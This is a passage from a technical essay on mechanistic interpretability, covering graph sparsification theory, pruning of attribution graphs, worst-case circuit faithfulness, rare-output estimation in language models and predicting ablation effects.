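The total is 19, which is n − 1 for 20 nodes. The bridge is five times as likely to be drawn each time as any other edge, although it has a hundredth of the weight. In a variant, each edge is kept separately with probability min(1, c·wₑRₑ) for some c of at least 1, so the bridge is always kept. With c = 2.5, each of the other edges is kept with probability 1/2, and its weight doubles if it is kept.

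A rule that keeps the largest edges drops the bridge first. This removes only about 0.01% of the total edge weight, but it splits the graph into two pieces, and the value of the cut between them falls from 0.01 to zero, a relative error of 100%. Spielman and Srivastava similarly point out that methods that bound only the overall size of the error in a matrix would preserve only the large cuts if applied to graphs.

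The pruning rule for attribution graphs is less crude than this, because it divides each edge's weight by the total input to its target. A weak edge that is the only input to an influential node therefore counts as 100% of that node's input and survives. The bridge in this example would still be at risk of being pruned, because the node it reaches has nine other edges of weight 1, so the bridge supplies only about 0.1% of the total.

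Whether the lost bridge matters depends on what the graph is for. If the graph only has to explain the output on one prompt, a signal of 0.01 may well be negligible, and the reader doesn't need a guarantee on the relative error of every cut. The loss does matter if the same connection could carry a much larger signal on another prompt, because the pruned graph would have no route for that signal.

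### Why direction rules out a general sparsifier

The results so far are for undirected graphs, in which an edge from u to v is also an edge from v to u. Edges in a circuit go one way, from earlier components to later ones. For directed graphs, the value of a cut counts only the edges that leave a chosen set of nodes S, and under that definition some graphs have no sparsifier. *Almost-Linear-Time Algorithms for Markov Chains and New Spectral Primitives for Directed Graphs* (Cohen, Kelner and colleagues, 2016) gives a short proof. Suppose every node in a set A has an edge to every node in a set B.

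- For any a in A and b in B, let S contain a and all of B except b. The only edge that leaves S is a → b.
- Dropping that edge changes the value of the cut from 1 to 0, and no reweighting of the other edges can make up for it. A sparsifier must therefore keep all |A| × |B| edges.

An attribution graph has this structure between any two neighbouring layers of features, since features in the same layer don't feed each other. If S also includes everything in later layers, a → b is still the only edge that leaves S, because later layers don't feed back to earlier ones. A graph that preserves every directed cut therefore has to keep this edge, however small its weight.

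*Sparsification of Directed Graphs via Cut Balance* (Cen, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) points out that the obstacle remains even for cut sketches, which are compact data structures that need not be graphs but still allow the cut values to be recovered.

Cohen and colleagues recover sparsification for Eulerian graphs, in which the total weight entering each node equals the total weight leaving it. The same then holds for any set of nodes, so no cut can have a single light edge in one direction and a mass of edges in the other. They also need a new definition of approximation, because xᵀLx ignores direction. Under the old one, a cycle of one-way edges and a cycle of two-way edges would count as equivalent. Their definition requires

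‖U^(+/2) (L̃ − L) U^(+/2)‖ ≤ ε, where U = (L + Lᵀ)/2

U is the Laplacian of the graph with its directions removed, and U^(+/2) is the square root of its pseudoinverse. The condition requires the change in the directed Laplacian to be small compared with U. The algorithm splits the graph into well-connected clusters, samples edges within each cluster, and adds a few patching edges so that inflow still equals outflow at every node. The result has Õ(n/ε²) edges, where Õ leaves out constant and logarithmic factors. *Better Sparsifiers for Directed Eulerian Graphs* (Sachdeva, Thudi and Zhao, 2023) has since reduced the logarithmic factors.

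The result extends to every strongly connected graph, one where each node can reach every other, because its edge weights can be rescaled to make it Eulerian. A transformer's graph is not strongly connected, because no path leads from the output back to the input within one forward pass.

Cen and colleagues cover the graphs between these two extremes. They call a graph β-balanced if no cut is more than β times as heavy in one direction as in the other. Eulerian graphs have β = 1, and graphs that are not strongly connected have infinite β. A β-balanced graph has a cut sparsifier with Õ(βn/ε²) edges, and they prove that the linear dependence on β is unavoidable. Even in a badly balanced graph, their method preserves all the cuts that are β-balanced. This helps little with a feedforward model, because a cut between the early and late layers has all its weight in one direction, and the flow from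 early to late layers is what a circuit is meant to show.

Adding return edges could get around the problem. The pruning rule for attribution graphs computes shares that amount to a random walk from the output back towards the prompt. If every node without inputs had an edge back to the output, the nodes that influence the output would form a strongly connected graph, and the theorem of Cohen and colleagues would apply. But it would guarantee only that sparsification preserves the random walk, which ignores signs and therefore cancellation.

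### Signs, prompts and thresholds

The sparsifiers above also require non-negative weights, while an edge in a circuit can push its target up or down. The node from the earlier example has inputs of +0.9, −0.8 and +0.1, which sum to 0.2. If a sparsifier preserved the positive total and the negative total to within 1% each, the errors could add up to 0.018, which is 9% of the net input. In general, cancellation can magnify a relative error by the ratio of the absolute total to the net result, here 1.8/0.2 = 9. This ratio is infinite if the inputs cancel exactly.

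The edge weights also depend on the prompt, because feature activations change with every input. For edges between token positions, the connection itself also changes with attention. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes single edges in these graphs as modulated by dozens of attention components, so an edge's weight can shift whenever one of those components attends to different positions. A sparsifier of one prompt's graph would therefore guarantee nothing about the next prompt's graph.

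Nonlinearities can also amplify the errors that pruning introduces. The features of Ameisen and colleagues use an activation function called JumpReLU, which outputs zero until its input exceeds a threshold and then outputs the input unchanged. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 1 and receives 1.02. If pruning removes an input of 0.05, the feature receives 0.97 and switches off, so a 5% error in its input becomes a 100% error in its output. Near a threshold, a bound on the input error therefore does not give a bound on the output error.

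Finally, the pruning rules do not reweight the edges they keep. Suppose a node receives one input of 1 and a hundred inputs of 0.01, for a total of 2. A threshold that keeps only the large input gives a total of 1. Keeping the large input, sampling each small one with probability 0.2, and multiplying the sampled ones by 5 gives a total of 2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Batson and colleagues note that for some graphs, even ones whose edges all have equal weight, every good sparsifier needs edges of widely varying weights.

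Mean ablation partly compensates by keeping the total correct on average over the reference prompts, but it loses the variation in the dropped edges' contributions from prompt to prompt.

Reweighting also makes the graph harder to interpret. In the example, a surviving small edge has a weight of 0.05, five times its true strength, because it also represents four edges that were removed. A reader who took the weight literally would overestimate the effect of cutting that connection by a factor of five. A sparsifier preserves the behaviour of the whole graph by changing the weights of individual edges, which circuit researchers usually want to interpret.

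### What holds for the graph of one prompt

An exact error formula is still available for a single prompt. With attention patterns frozen and the set of active features fixed, the replacement model is linear, and linear algebra handles signs and directions without difficulty. Let A be the matrix whose entry in row t, column s is the signed virtual weight from s to t on that prompt, with no absolute values and no division by totals. Let A′ be the same matrix after pruning, with the surviving weights unchanged. As before, B = (I − A)⁻¹ − I adds up the effects along all paths, and B′ does so for the pruned graph. Then

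B − B′ = (I − A)⁻¹ (A − A′) (I − A′)⁻¹

To check it, write A − A′ as (I − A′) − (I − A) and multiply out.

The formula reads from right to left. A signal travels to the source of a dropped edge through surviving edges, crosses the dropped edge, and continues to its destination by any route in the full graph, so each lost path counts exactly once, at its first dropped edge. An edge's weight alone therefore doesn't determine how much its removal matters. If one unit of signal reaches the source, dropping an edge of weight 0.01 shifts the output by 0.005 when the edge's target has a total effect on the output of 0.5 per unit, and by 0.2 when that effect is 20.

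When many edges go at once, their effects add up with their signs. Suppose pruning removes 1,000 edges, each of which would have moved an output logit by 0.01:

| Direction of the 1,000 effects | Typical shift in the logit | Change in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 10 | × 22,000 |
| 55% one way, 45% the other | About 1 | × 2.7 |
| Random, with even chances | About 0.32 | × 1.4 |

In the last row, the effects are independent, so their variances add to 1,000 × 0.01² = 0.1, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.32. The middle row shows that even slight alignment produces a larger shift. With 550 effects in one direction and 450 in the other, the 100 left over add up to a net shift of 100 × 0.01 = 1.

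Discarding weak edges is therefore safe if they behave like independent noise, but potentially disastrous otherwise. A threshold on absolute size can't distinguish the two cases, so on its own it guarantees only the worst-case bound in the first row, which is the number of dropped edges times the largest effect any of them could have. There is also no general reason to expect independence, because training adjusts all the weights together. If a model spread a tendency, such as a reluctance to discuss some subject, over a thousand small connections, those connections would all push the output in the same direction.

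For a given prompt, the signed total of the dropped effects is easy to compute by running the linear graph with and without the dropped edges and comparing the outputs. This check would catch the kind of cancellation that the completeness score misses. Tools that prune attribution graphs could report the difference alongside the existing scores.

The formula applies only to the full and pruned graphs of one prompt, with the same features active in both. A different prompt has a different A, and so does the same prompt after an intervention strong enough to switch features on or off. The formula also does not account for the replacement model's own errors.

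### Compressing networks with error bounds

No published work appears to apply spectral sparsification to an interpretability graph. The closest in technique is *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026), which computes the Laplacian of an attribution graph and uses it to group related features into clusters. A second neural network then searches the clusters for a circuit. On modular arithmetic, the resulting circuits of 49 to 347 nodes preserved 91% of the model's behaviour, measured on test inputs. The paper's one theorem concerns the search time and does not bound the error from leaving out parts of the graph.

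The nearest real transfer of the theory comes from work on making networks smaller and cheaper to run. Baykal, Liebenwein and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Dependent Coresets for Compressing Neural Networks with Applications to Generalization Bounds*, thin out the connections of a trained network by weighted sampling, much as Spielman and Srivastava do for graphs, and prove a bound on the change in the output. Their method, CoreNet, applies to fully connected networks with ReLU activations, which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero. It treats each neuron's positive and negative incoming weights separately. Within each group, every connection j gets a sensitivity

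sⱼ = max over sample inputs x of [ wⱼaⱼ(x) / Σₖ wₖaₖ(x) ]

where wⱼ is the weight and aⱼ(x) the activation that it multiplies. The method draws m connections at random, with probabilities qⱼ proportional to their sensitivities, and adds wⱼ/(m qⱼ) to a connection's new weight each time it comes up.

This formula takes the maximum over samples, whereas most circuit-finding methods average an edge's effect over prompts. If a connection supplies 60% of a neuron's input on one sample in 500 and nothing on the rest, its average share is 0.12%. A rule based on averages would discard it early, but its sensitivity of 0.6 makes it one of the connections most likely to survive.

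CoreNet also accounts explicitly for cancellation. For each layer, it estimates the ratio of absolute to net input, which was 9 in the example above, and tightens the error tolerance by the product of these ratios over all later layers. A ratio of 9 in each of three successive layers would tighten the tolerance by a factor of 729. The number of samples grows with the inverse square of the tolerance, so it would rise by a factor of about 530,000, which in practice means keeping every connection.

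*SiPPing Neural Networks* (Baykal, Liebenwein et al., 2019), a follow-up, extends the approach to convolutional and recurrent networks and compares sampling with keeping only the most sensitive connections. The comparison is useful for judging circuits because it shows that keeping the most sensitive connections can also have an error guarantee. When all weights and activations are non-negative, the relative error is at most a constant times the total sensitivity of the dropped connections. This bound is small when a few connections contribute most of the neuron's input. When the input is spread across many small connections, keeping only the most sensitive ones always underestimates it, and the error grows as fewer are kept, while sampling remains correct on average. The algorithm therefore computes both bounds for each group of weights and uses the method with the smaller one.

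These proofs do not apply directly to attribution graphs or to transformers. The 2019 analysis assumes activation functions whose output never changes by more than their input does, and JumpReLU violates this at its threshold. Both papers treat a layer as a fixed linear map followed by such a function, but attention multiplies signals that both depend on the input. Work on certified circuits tries to prove that a particular circuit matches its model without relying on sparsification.

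The guarantee also depends on where the inputs come from. CoreNet's theorem says that

P( f̂(x) is within a factor of 1 ± ε of f(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ

where f is the original network, f̂ is the compressed one, and the bound holds for each output separately. The probability covers both the random choice of connections and a random input x drawn from the same distribution as the samples used to compute the sensitivities. This is more than a circuit's average score offers, since it covers inputs that nobody tested. But it permits failure on a fraction δ of cases. With δ = 0.01, a compressed network could go wrong on every harmful request and still satisfy the theorem, provided that such requests make up less than 1% of the inputs. A person who writes a prompt in order to get around a model's safeguards isn't drawing from the distribution at all, and for that prompt the theorem gives no bound.

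## Average agreement and rare inputs

The usual faithfulness scores can also hide rare failures, because they average over prompts. Suppose a circuit matches its model perfectly except on one input in 100,000, where the KL divergence is 10 nats. That failure is severe, because if the model is almost certain of a token, the circuit gives that token a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Yet it adds only 10/100,000 = 0.0001 nats to the mean.

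A test is also unlikely to include such an input. The chance that n random prompts include at least one is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ, which is about 1% for 1,000 prompts and reaches 95% at about 300,000.

### Looking for the worst case

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked at the top of the range of divergences as well as the mean. They tested three circuits that other researchers had found:

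- the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small
- the "greater-than" circuit, also in GPT-2 small, which completes a span of years with a later year
- the docstring circuit in a small four-layer model, which supplies the next parameter name in Python documentation

For each circuit, they paired every one of 1,000 clean prompts with every one of 1,000 corrupted prompts, giving a million pairs. They then resample-ablated everything outside the circuit and measured the KL divergence from the full model. They ran a second test with pairs matched as in the original studies, which for IOI means that both prompts mention the same place and the same object.

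| Circuit | Pairing | Mean | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Free | 5.15 | 9.25 | 10.81 | 14.64 |
| IOI | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 3.85 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | Free | 3.91 | 8.03 | 9.46 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 6.06 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | Free | 2.09 | 4.23 | 4.63 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

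With free pairing, the IOI circuit matches the model poorly even on a typical prompt. One objection is that this test is harsher than anything the circuit was built for, since its discoverers never replaced the signals outside it with signals about a different place or object. In reply, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that the published explanation of the circuit doesn't involve the place or the object, that the model needs neither to pick the name, and that the mixed prompts still follow the same narrow template. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the circuit as a full account of how the model picks the name. But free pairing also changes what is being tested, because it removes whatever the model normally infers from the place and the object, while the original test kept that information.

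The matched results avoid this dispute, and they still show the IOI circuit failing badly on some inputs. Its maximum is 15 standard deviations above its mean. In all ten of the worst matched pairs the paper lists, the circuit names the giver instead of the recipient. In one, Stephen and Jacob are at a house, and the prompt ends with "Jacob gave a necklace to". The model continues with "Stephen" and the circuit with "Jacob".

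When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso grouped the freely paired prompts by object, the romantic objects "kiss" and "necklace" had especially high divergences, although some other objects also did poorly and the worst pair involved a basketball. They suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but become active when a romantic object appears, but they did not test this. Three of the dataset's eight objects (ring, kiss and necklace) are romantic, so these prompts are common in the test. The circuit could do even worse on objects that the dataset leaves out.

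The exact figures for free pairing are somewhat uncertain because some of the paper's listed results conflict. The ten worst IOI pairs all have divergences above 13 nats, but for two of them the paper lists the right name as the circuit's most likely token. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so the circuit must give its most likely token a probability of at least 1 in 50,257. If the model is nearly certain of that same token, as the listed scores indicate, the divergence can't be much above 10.8 nats. Either the listed outputs or the listed divergences must be wrong. The matched examples show no such conflict, so their figures are safer to rely on.

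The greater-than circuit matches the model much better. Even in its ten worst freely paired cases, its most likely token is the same as the model's. The worst cases combine a late starting year such as 1694, which leaves only five valid endings, with a corrupted prompt whose year ends in 01, which allows almost any ending. A reader of the circuit could have predicted this pattern. With matched pairs, the remaining difference is in which valid endings are more likely. After "1520 to 15", the model favours round numbers such as 30, while the circuit favours 21, 22 and 23.

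### How many samples a percentile needs

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also prove how many samples it takes to put an upper bound on a high percentile. Let x_p be the true value that a fraction p of the divergences fall below. Draw n independent samples and sort them from low to high. The estimate x̂ is the value at position ⌈(p + ε)n⌉, where ε is a small safety margin and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Then

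Pr(x̂ ≥ x_p) = F(⌈(p + ε)n⌉ − 1; n, p)

where F(k; n, p) is the probability of at most k successes in n independent trials, each with success probability p. A "success" here is a sample that falls below x_p. The estimate is too low only if at least ⌈(p + ε)n⌉ samples do so.

For the 99th percentile, with ε = 0.005 and 95% confidence, the formula requires 1,049 samples. The estimate is the sixth-largest value. On average, about ten samples exceed the true 99th percentile. The estimate is too low only if five or fewer do, which happens just under 5% of the time.

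Testing for rarer failures takes many more samples. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence and ε = 0.0005 takes 31,236 samples. Bounding the 99.999th percentile, which is relevant to a failure on one input in 100,000, takes about 300,000 for 95% confidence, even if the tester uses the largest sampled value as the bound. A bound on a percentile also doesn't limit the values above it. For the IOI circuit with matched pairs, the 99th percentile is 2.49 nats and the maximum is 8.83.

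The formula assumes independent samples. The million freely paired cases reuse the same 1,000 clean prompts, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso conservatively count them as 1,000 samples, which gives 93% confidence for the 99th percentile. They drew the matched pairs independently, so the formula applies to all million pairs. In both cases, the bound covers only prompts from the same template and word lists.

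### The same task in a different form

Small changes to a task can be enough to make its circuit fail. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote 32 variants of four tasks. They changed the complexity, the syntax or the subject matter but kept the rule that determines the answer. One IOI variant, for example, has three people instead of two. Using EAP-IG, they found a circuit for each variant, with 5% of the model's edges, and tested it on related variants. Across three models, this gave 136 pairs of variants:

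| Outcome | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both circuits work on the other variant | 43 |
| Only one of them does | 86 |
| Neither does | 7 |

A circuit failed if it scored below the other variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise, so some of these failures may be small, but others are large. In the entity-binding task, the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks what one of the boxes contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object on the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. However, all nine pairs for a task of continuing a repeated sequence worked in both directions.

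A high score does not even show that a circuit contains a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues gave EAP-IG a dataset that was half arithmetic and half entity binding and ran it on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An even mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

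The mixed circuit did at least as well on each task as the circuit made for that task. Most of its edges appeared in only one of the two separate circuits, 15% in the arithmetic circuit and 55% in the entity-binding one.

In an even mixture, many examples use each mechanism, but Rai and colleagues warn that averaging may recover only part of a mechanism that few examples use. To address this, they group the prompts by their individual edge scores and find a circuit for each group. This separated the two variants in the seven pairs where neither variant's circuit worked on the other. For the remaining pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups. Grouping also cannot help with an input that the dataset lacks, and a dataset of 1,000 prompts will almost always lack a one-in-100,000 case.

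### Simplified models outside their training data

Simplifications other than edge pruning can fail in the same way. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, 2023) trained two-layer transformers to close brackets in strings with 20 bracket types and up to 10 levels of nesting. They then simplified the second attention layer. In one version, they kept only a few dimensions of the vectors that determine where attention goes, choosing those dimensions using a sample of training strings. In another, they forced all the attention onto the highest-scoring token.

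The simplified model, with just four dimensions, made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. A researcher who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

Single-token attention produced the opposite error. The simplified model closely matched the original except on strings nested more deeply than any in training, where the original closed about 75% of the brackets correctly and the simplified model did slightly better. This error is more dangerous for safety because it makes the original look more reliable than it is. Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps when they trained larger models on Java code and tested them on other programming languages.

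None of these methods removes edges, so the results are only indirect evidence about circuits. But mean ablation also relies on a sample of ordinary inputs, so it could discard information that matters only on other inputs.

### A parallel from compressed networks

Engineers who compress neural networks have also found that a good average can hide losses concentrated on certain inputs. The comparison is loose because they remove individual weights instead of edges between components, and they often keep training the network while they prune, so the remaining weights can adapt. A circuit is not retrained, but it has to reproduce only one behaviour.

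In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues trained image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with 30 networks at each of several pruning levels. Removing 90% of the weights reduced average accuracy from 76.7% to 72.6%, but accuracy on 637 of the classes changed by significantly more or less than the average. For 10.3% of the test images, the pruned networks' most common label differed from that of the unpruned networks.

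The affected images were hard to begin with. The unpruned networks classified only 40% of them correctly, compared with 77% of all test images. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe a sample of affected and unaffected images:

| Property | Affected images | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Requires a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab | 44% | 9% |
| Shows several objects | 59% | 40% |
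| Has a wrong or inadequate label | 20% | 9% |

Many of these images are ambiguous but not necessarily rare, and for some of them the new label is no worse than the old one. Some of the disagreement is probably also background noise, since storing the weights at 16-bit precision changed the usual label of about 4% of the images while barely changing average accuracy.

Later work suggests that much of the damage depends on how engineers prune. In her doctoral thesis, *On the Utility and Effects of Efficiency in Artificial Neural Networks*, Iofinova (2026) pruned networks that recognise attributes of faces. With longer training and a pruning rule that compares weights across the whole network, she could remove 90–95% of the weights without a significant rise in any measure of bias. When she removed more, some networks increasingly exaggerated correlations in the data, such as those between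 a person's sex and other attributes. She links this to a growing number of uncertain predictions. Average accuracy did not reveal this problem, since it was 90.4% for the unpruned networks and 91.5% with 99% of the weights removed.

Language models show a similar pattern under quantization, which stores weights at lower precision. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a finding that 5–13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong while overall accuracy fell by less than 2%. It also cites a study in which uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) summarises research finding that compression especially harms performance on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge, on long texts and in less widely used languages.

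### Estimating rare outputs directly

Several research groups have developed ways to estimate the probability of a rare output without waiting for it to occur. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested such methods on transformers of one, two and four layers. For eight kinds of random prompt, they ran the models on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) samples to measure how often each token was the model's top choice. They selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method then estimated those probabilities using only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to be of much use.

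The most accurate methods used importance sampling, which draws prompts from a different distribution q that makes the target token t more likely, then corrects for the change:

Pr(M(x) = t) = average over x drawn from q of [p(x)/q(x) if M(x) = t, otherwise 0]

Here M(x) is the model's top token for prompt x, and p is the original distribution of prompts. If q makes a prompt 1,000 times as likely as p does, a hit on that prompt counts as a thousandth of a hit. The weakness of this approach is that the search has to find prompts that produce the target.

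Wu and Hilton also tried a method that needs no such prompts. It splits the model's final activation on each prompt into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. With 65,536 samples, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial activations. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target. The method assumes the two parts are independent, which may not be true. It did worse than importance sampling but clearly better than a simpler extrapolation.

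That ranking depends on how one scores the estimates. Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that without the adjustment, importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens because it finds no prompt that produces them, while the recombination method tends to overestimate.

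Parulekar and Liu propose splitting the rare event into a series of more common ones. Their method measures how close each activation is to producing the target, keeps those that pass a low threshold, generates variations of them and repeats with a higher threshold. Six stages with a 1-in-10 chance each would give an estimate of one in a million. Their method was the most accurate for two of the three models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. With a heavy penalty for underestimates, the recombination method did better, so an auditor worried about a catastrophic output might prefer it.

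These tests all use small models and single tokens. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, worked with production models from Anthropic. For each query, they estimated the probability of an undesirable response. They then extrapolated how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries, using the rule

−ln p_max(n) ≈ c · n^(−k)

where p_max(n) is the probability that only one query in n exceeds, and c and k are constants fitted to the ten highest-risk queries in the test. Suppose this probability is 1 in 10,000 for n = 100 and 1 in 1,000 for n = 1,000. Its logarithm has shrunk by a quarter. If the same thing happens with every further tenfold increase, the probability is about 1 in 180 for 10,000 queries and 1 in 50 for 100,000.

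When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones, so it doesn't cover people who adapt their prompts to the model.

Repeating a single query can also produce rare outputs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. When the model always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. Using importance sampling, they estimated the probability of a harmful answer with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling needs. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation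 in Language Models* (2026) instead samples from the unmodified model but concentrates sampling on promising partial answers. It describes rare-event analysis of language models as still at an early stage.

These studies all estimate rare outputs in whole models, and none reports a test on a pruned circuit. Such a test looks feasible, since a circuit with ablations still produces a probability for every token. The rare event could be a large disagreement between the model and the circuit, such as a divergence above 10 nats. A method like Parulekar and Liu's could then approach that threshold in stages of, say, 1, 3, 6 and 10 nats, but it would have to search over prompts or track the activations of the model and the circuit together.

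Another test is to estimate the probability that the model and the circuit each produce the same harmful output. If the probability were one in a million for the model and one in a billion for the circuit, the circuit would be missing most of what produces that output. Equal probabilities would be weaker evidence, because the two could produce the output on different prompts. Like CoreNet's guarantee, both tests would cover only the chosen distribution of prompts.

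## Predicting the effect of ablations from a pruned graph

A circuit can match its model's output on every prompt and still fail to predict the effect of ablating a component, which a developer needs to know before disabling it. Ablating a single edge or feature in the graph often has the same effect as ablating it in the model. The graph's predictions become less accurate as the effect spreads through later layers, and they can fail completely when the model has a backup for the ablated component.

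### Where the graph and the model agree

Bhaskar and colleagues tested this on circuits from Edge Pruning, their method of learning which edges to keep. They removed each edge e of a circuit C twice, once from the model M and once from the circuit, and measured the KL divergence from the intact model each time:

mₑ = D(M‖M∖{e})  and  cₑ = D(M‖C∖{e})

Bhaskar and colleagues compared the effect of ablating each circuit edge in the circuit and in the full model. They used four tasks on GPT-2 small: two versions of indirect object identification (IOI), completing a span of years, and choosing between "he" and "she". The circuits held between 1.2% and 3.6% of the model's edges. On all four tasks, the two effects rose together almost linearly, and every circuit edge that mattered to the model also mattered to the circuit. Some edges had no effect in the model but a slight effect in the circuit.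 Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that the circuits may lack backups that the model has, and they advise checking any insight from a circuit on the full model.

The test covers only edges inside the circuit. The circuit implies that ablating any other edge does nothing, because pruning has already removed it. Some of these predictions depend on chance. When Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning from 12 random starting points, the circuits were about equally large and equally faithful, but two circuits typically shared only 50–70% of the edges that appeared in either. At 60%, a quarter of each circuit's edges are missing from the other, so the two circuits give different predictions about whether ablating those edges would matter.

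Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the attribution graphs of 20 prompts and recorded how much the activations of later features changed. The Spearman correlation between these changes and the graph's influence scores was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph put the effects in exactly the right order. Influence scores also predicted changes in the model's output better than direct edge weights or the features' own activations did. But the Spearman correlation compares only the order of the effects and, in this case, ignores their signs, so it doesn't show that a reader could predict how far a feature will move or in which direction.

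The way Ameisen and colleagues intervene also favours agreement between the graph's predictions and the ablation results. They compute the changed MLP outputs once, hold them fixed over a range of layers, and let the model respond only after that range. They also freeze attention patterns throughout. A direct edge in the graph represents a linear effect under nearly the same conditions, so they describe its confirmation as "nearly forced". Knock-on effects are the real test. If feature A excites B and B excites C, suppressing A will almost certainly weaken B but may not weaken C.

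Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "36+59=" with 95, and its graph has separate pathways for the final digit and the approximate size of the sum. When researchers reversed the features for a final 6, the answer became 98, which is about the right size and ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. Reversing the features for a final 9 should likewise have produced 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The graph had correctly identified the pathway for the final digit, but not what the model would do without part of it.

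Ameisen and colleagues had to set many features to negative multiples of their normal activation because setting them to zero often changed the output too little to be useful. In an acronym example, reversing one feature had only a minor effect, and they had to set it to −5 times its normal activation to see a clear one. They suspect that the features capture only part of the underlying mechanisms. A graph can therefore identify the right mechanism even when zeroing its features changes the output less than the graph predicts.

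### Errors that grow with depth

Ameisen and colleagues also applied the same perturbations to the replacement model and the original and compared the resulting changes. One layer after the perturbation, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The normalised squared error was about 0.4, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the error from predicting no change.

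These two figures are consistent, because with a cosine similarity of 0.8 the error cannot fall below 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, even if the predicted change has the ideal length. Most of the error after one layer therefore seems to come from predicting the wrong direction. Over further layers, the direction gradually worsens, and the size of the predicted change can become extremely inaccurate, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that normalisation is the cause, because the original model rescales its activations in every layer and the replacement model does not.

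Predictions can also be wrong because the graph shows only the features that are active on the prompt. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and subjects suppress "can't answer" features. Ablating the features for a familiar name could activate the "can't answer" features and change the reply, but by default the graph for that prompt has no nodes for them.

### Features that switch on and off

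*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measures how often an ablation changes which features are active. The study uses sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a layer's activation as a weighted sum of a few features. A TopK autoencoder scores every feature and includes only the k features with the highest positive scores in the sum. Public autoencoders for the small model Pythia-70M select 16 of 32,768 features at each token position.

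Small changes in score can therefore have large effects. Suppose the lowest selected feature has a score of 1.00 and the next feature has 0.98. An ablation raises the second score to 1.01 and leaves the first unchanged. The second feature is now selected instead of the first, so its weight rises from 0 to 1.01 and the first feature's weight falls from 1.00 to 0. A standard attribution graph keeps the original selection and predicts no change in either weight.

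In five public pairs of TopK autoencoders for adjacent layers, zeroing a single feature changed which features the next layer's autoencoder selected in 74–89% of cases. When the selection changed, the features that entered or left it accounted for 73–84% of the total squared change in the weights. Reducing a feature by only 10% changed the selection in 19–25% of cases.

Li's remedy is the margin graph, named after a feature's margin, the distance its score must move before it enters or leaves the selection. Let p be the scores before the ablation, Δp their predicted change, and z the weights of the selected features. The two predictions are

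standard graph: z + PΔp  and  margin graph: TopK(p + Δp)

where P sets the change to zero for every feature outside the original selection. The margin graph keeps the predicted scores of all features and selects again. The table gives the median error on one Pythia-70M pair, as a fraction of the true change:

| Change to one feature | Standard graph | Margin graph |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 0.739 | 0.121 |
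| Halved | 0.702 | 0.042 |
| Reduced by 10% | 0.017 | 0.010 |

The problem is much smaller for autoencoders that use every feature with a positive score, because each feature's activation then rises gradually from zero. For these autoencoders, the standard graph's error in predicting the effect of zeroing a feature was only 0.075. The features of Ameisen and colleagues are an intermediate case. They don't have to rank among the highest scores to be active, but they jump from zero when their input passes a threshold. Li did not test such features.

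The margin graph also loses its advantage when someone ablates many features at once. With all 16 active features set to zero, its error on the same pair was 0.670, against 0.631 for the standard graph. Rerunning the model gives the exact answer and was faster in Li's main timing test, taking 2.9 milliseconds for 48 interventions while the margin graph took 10.3.

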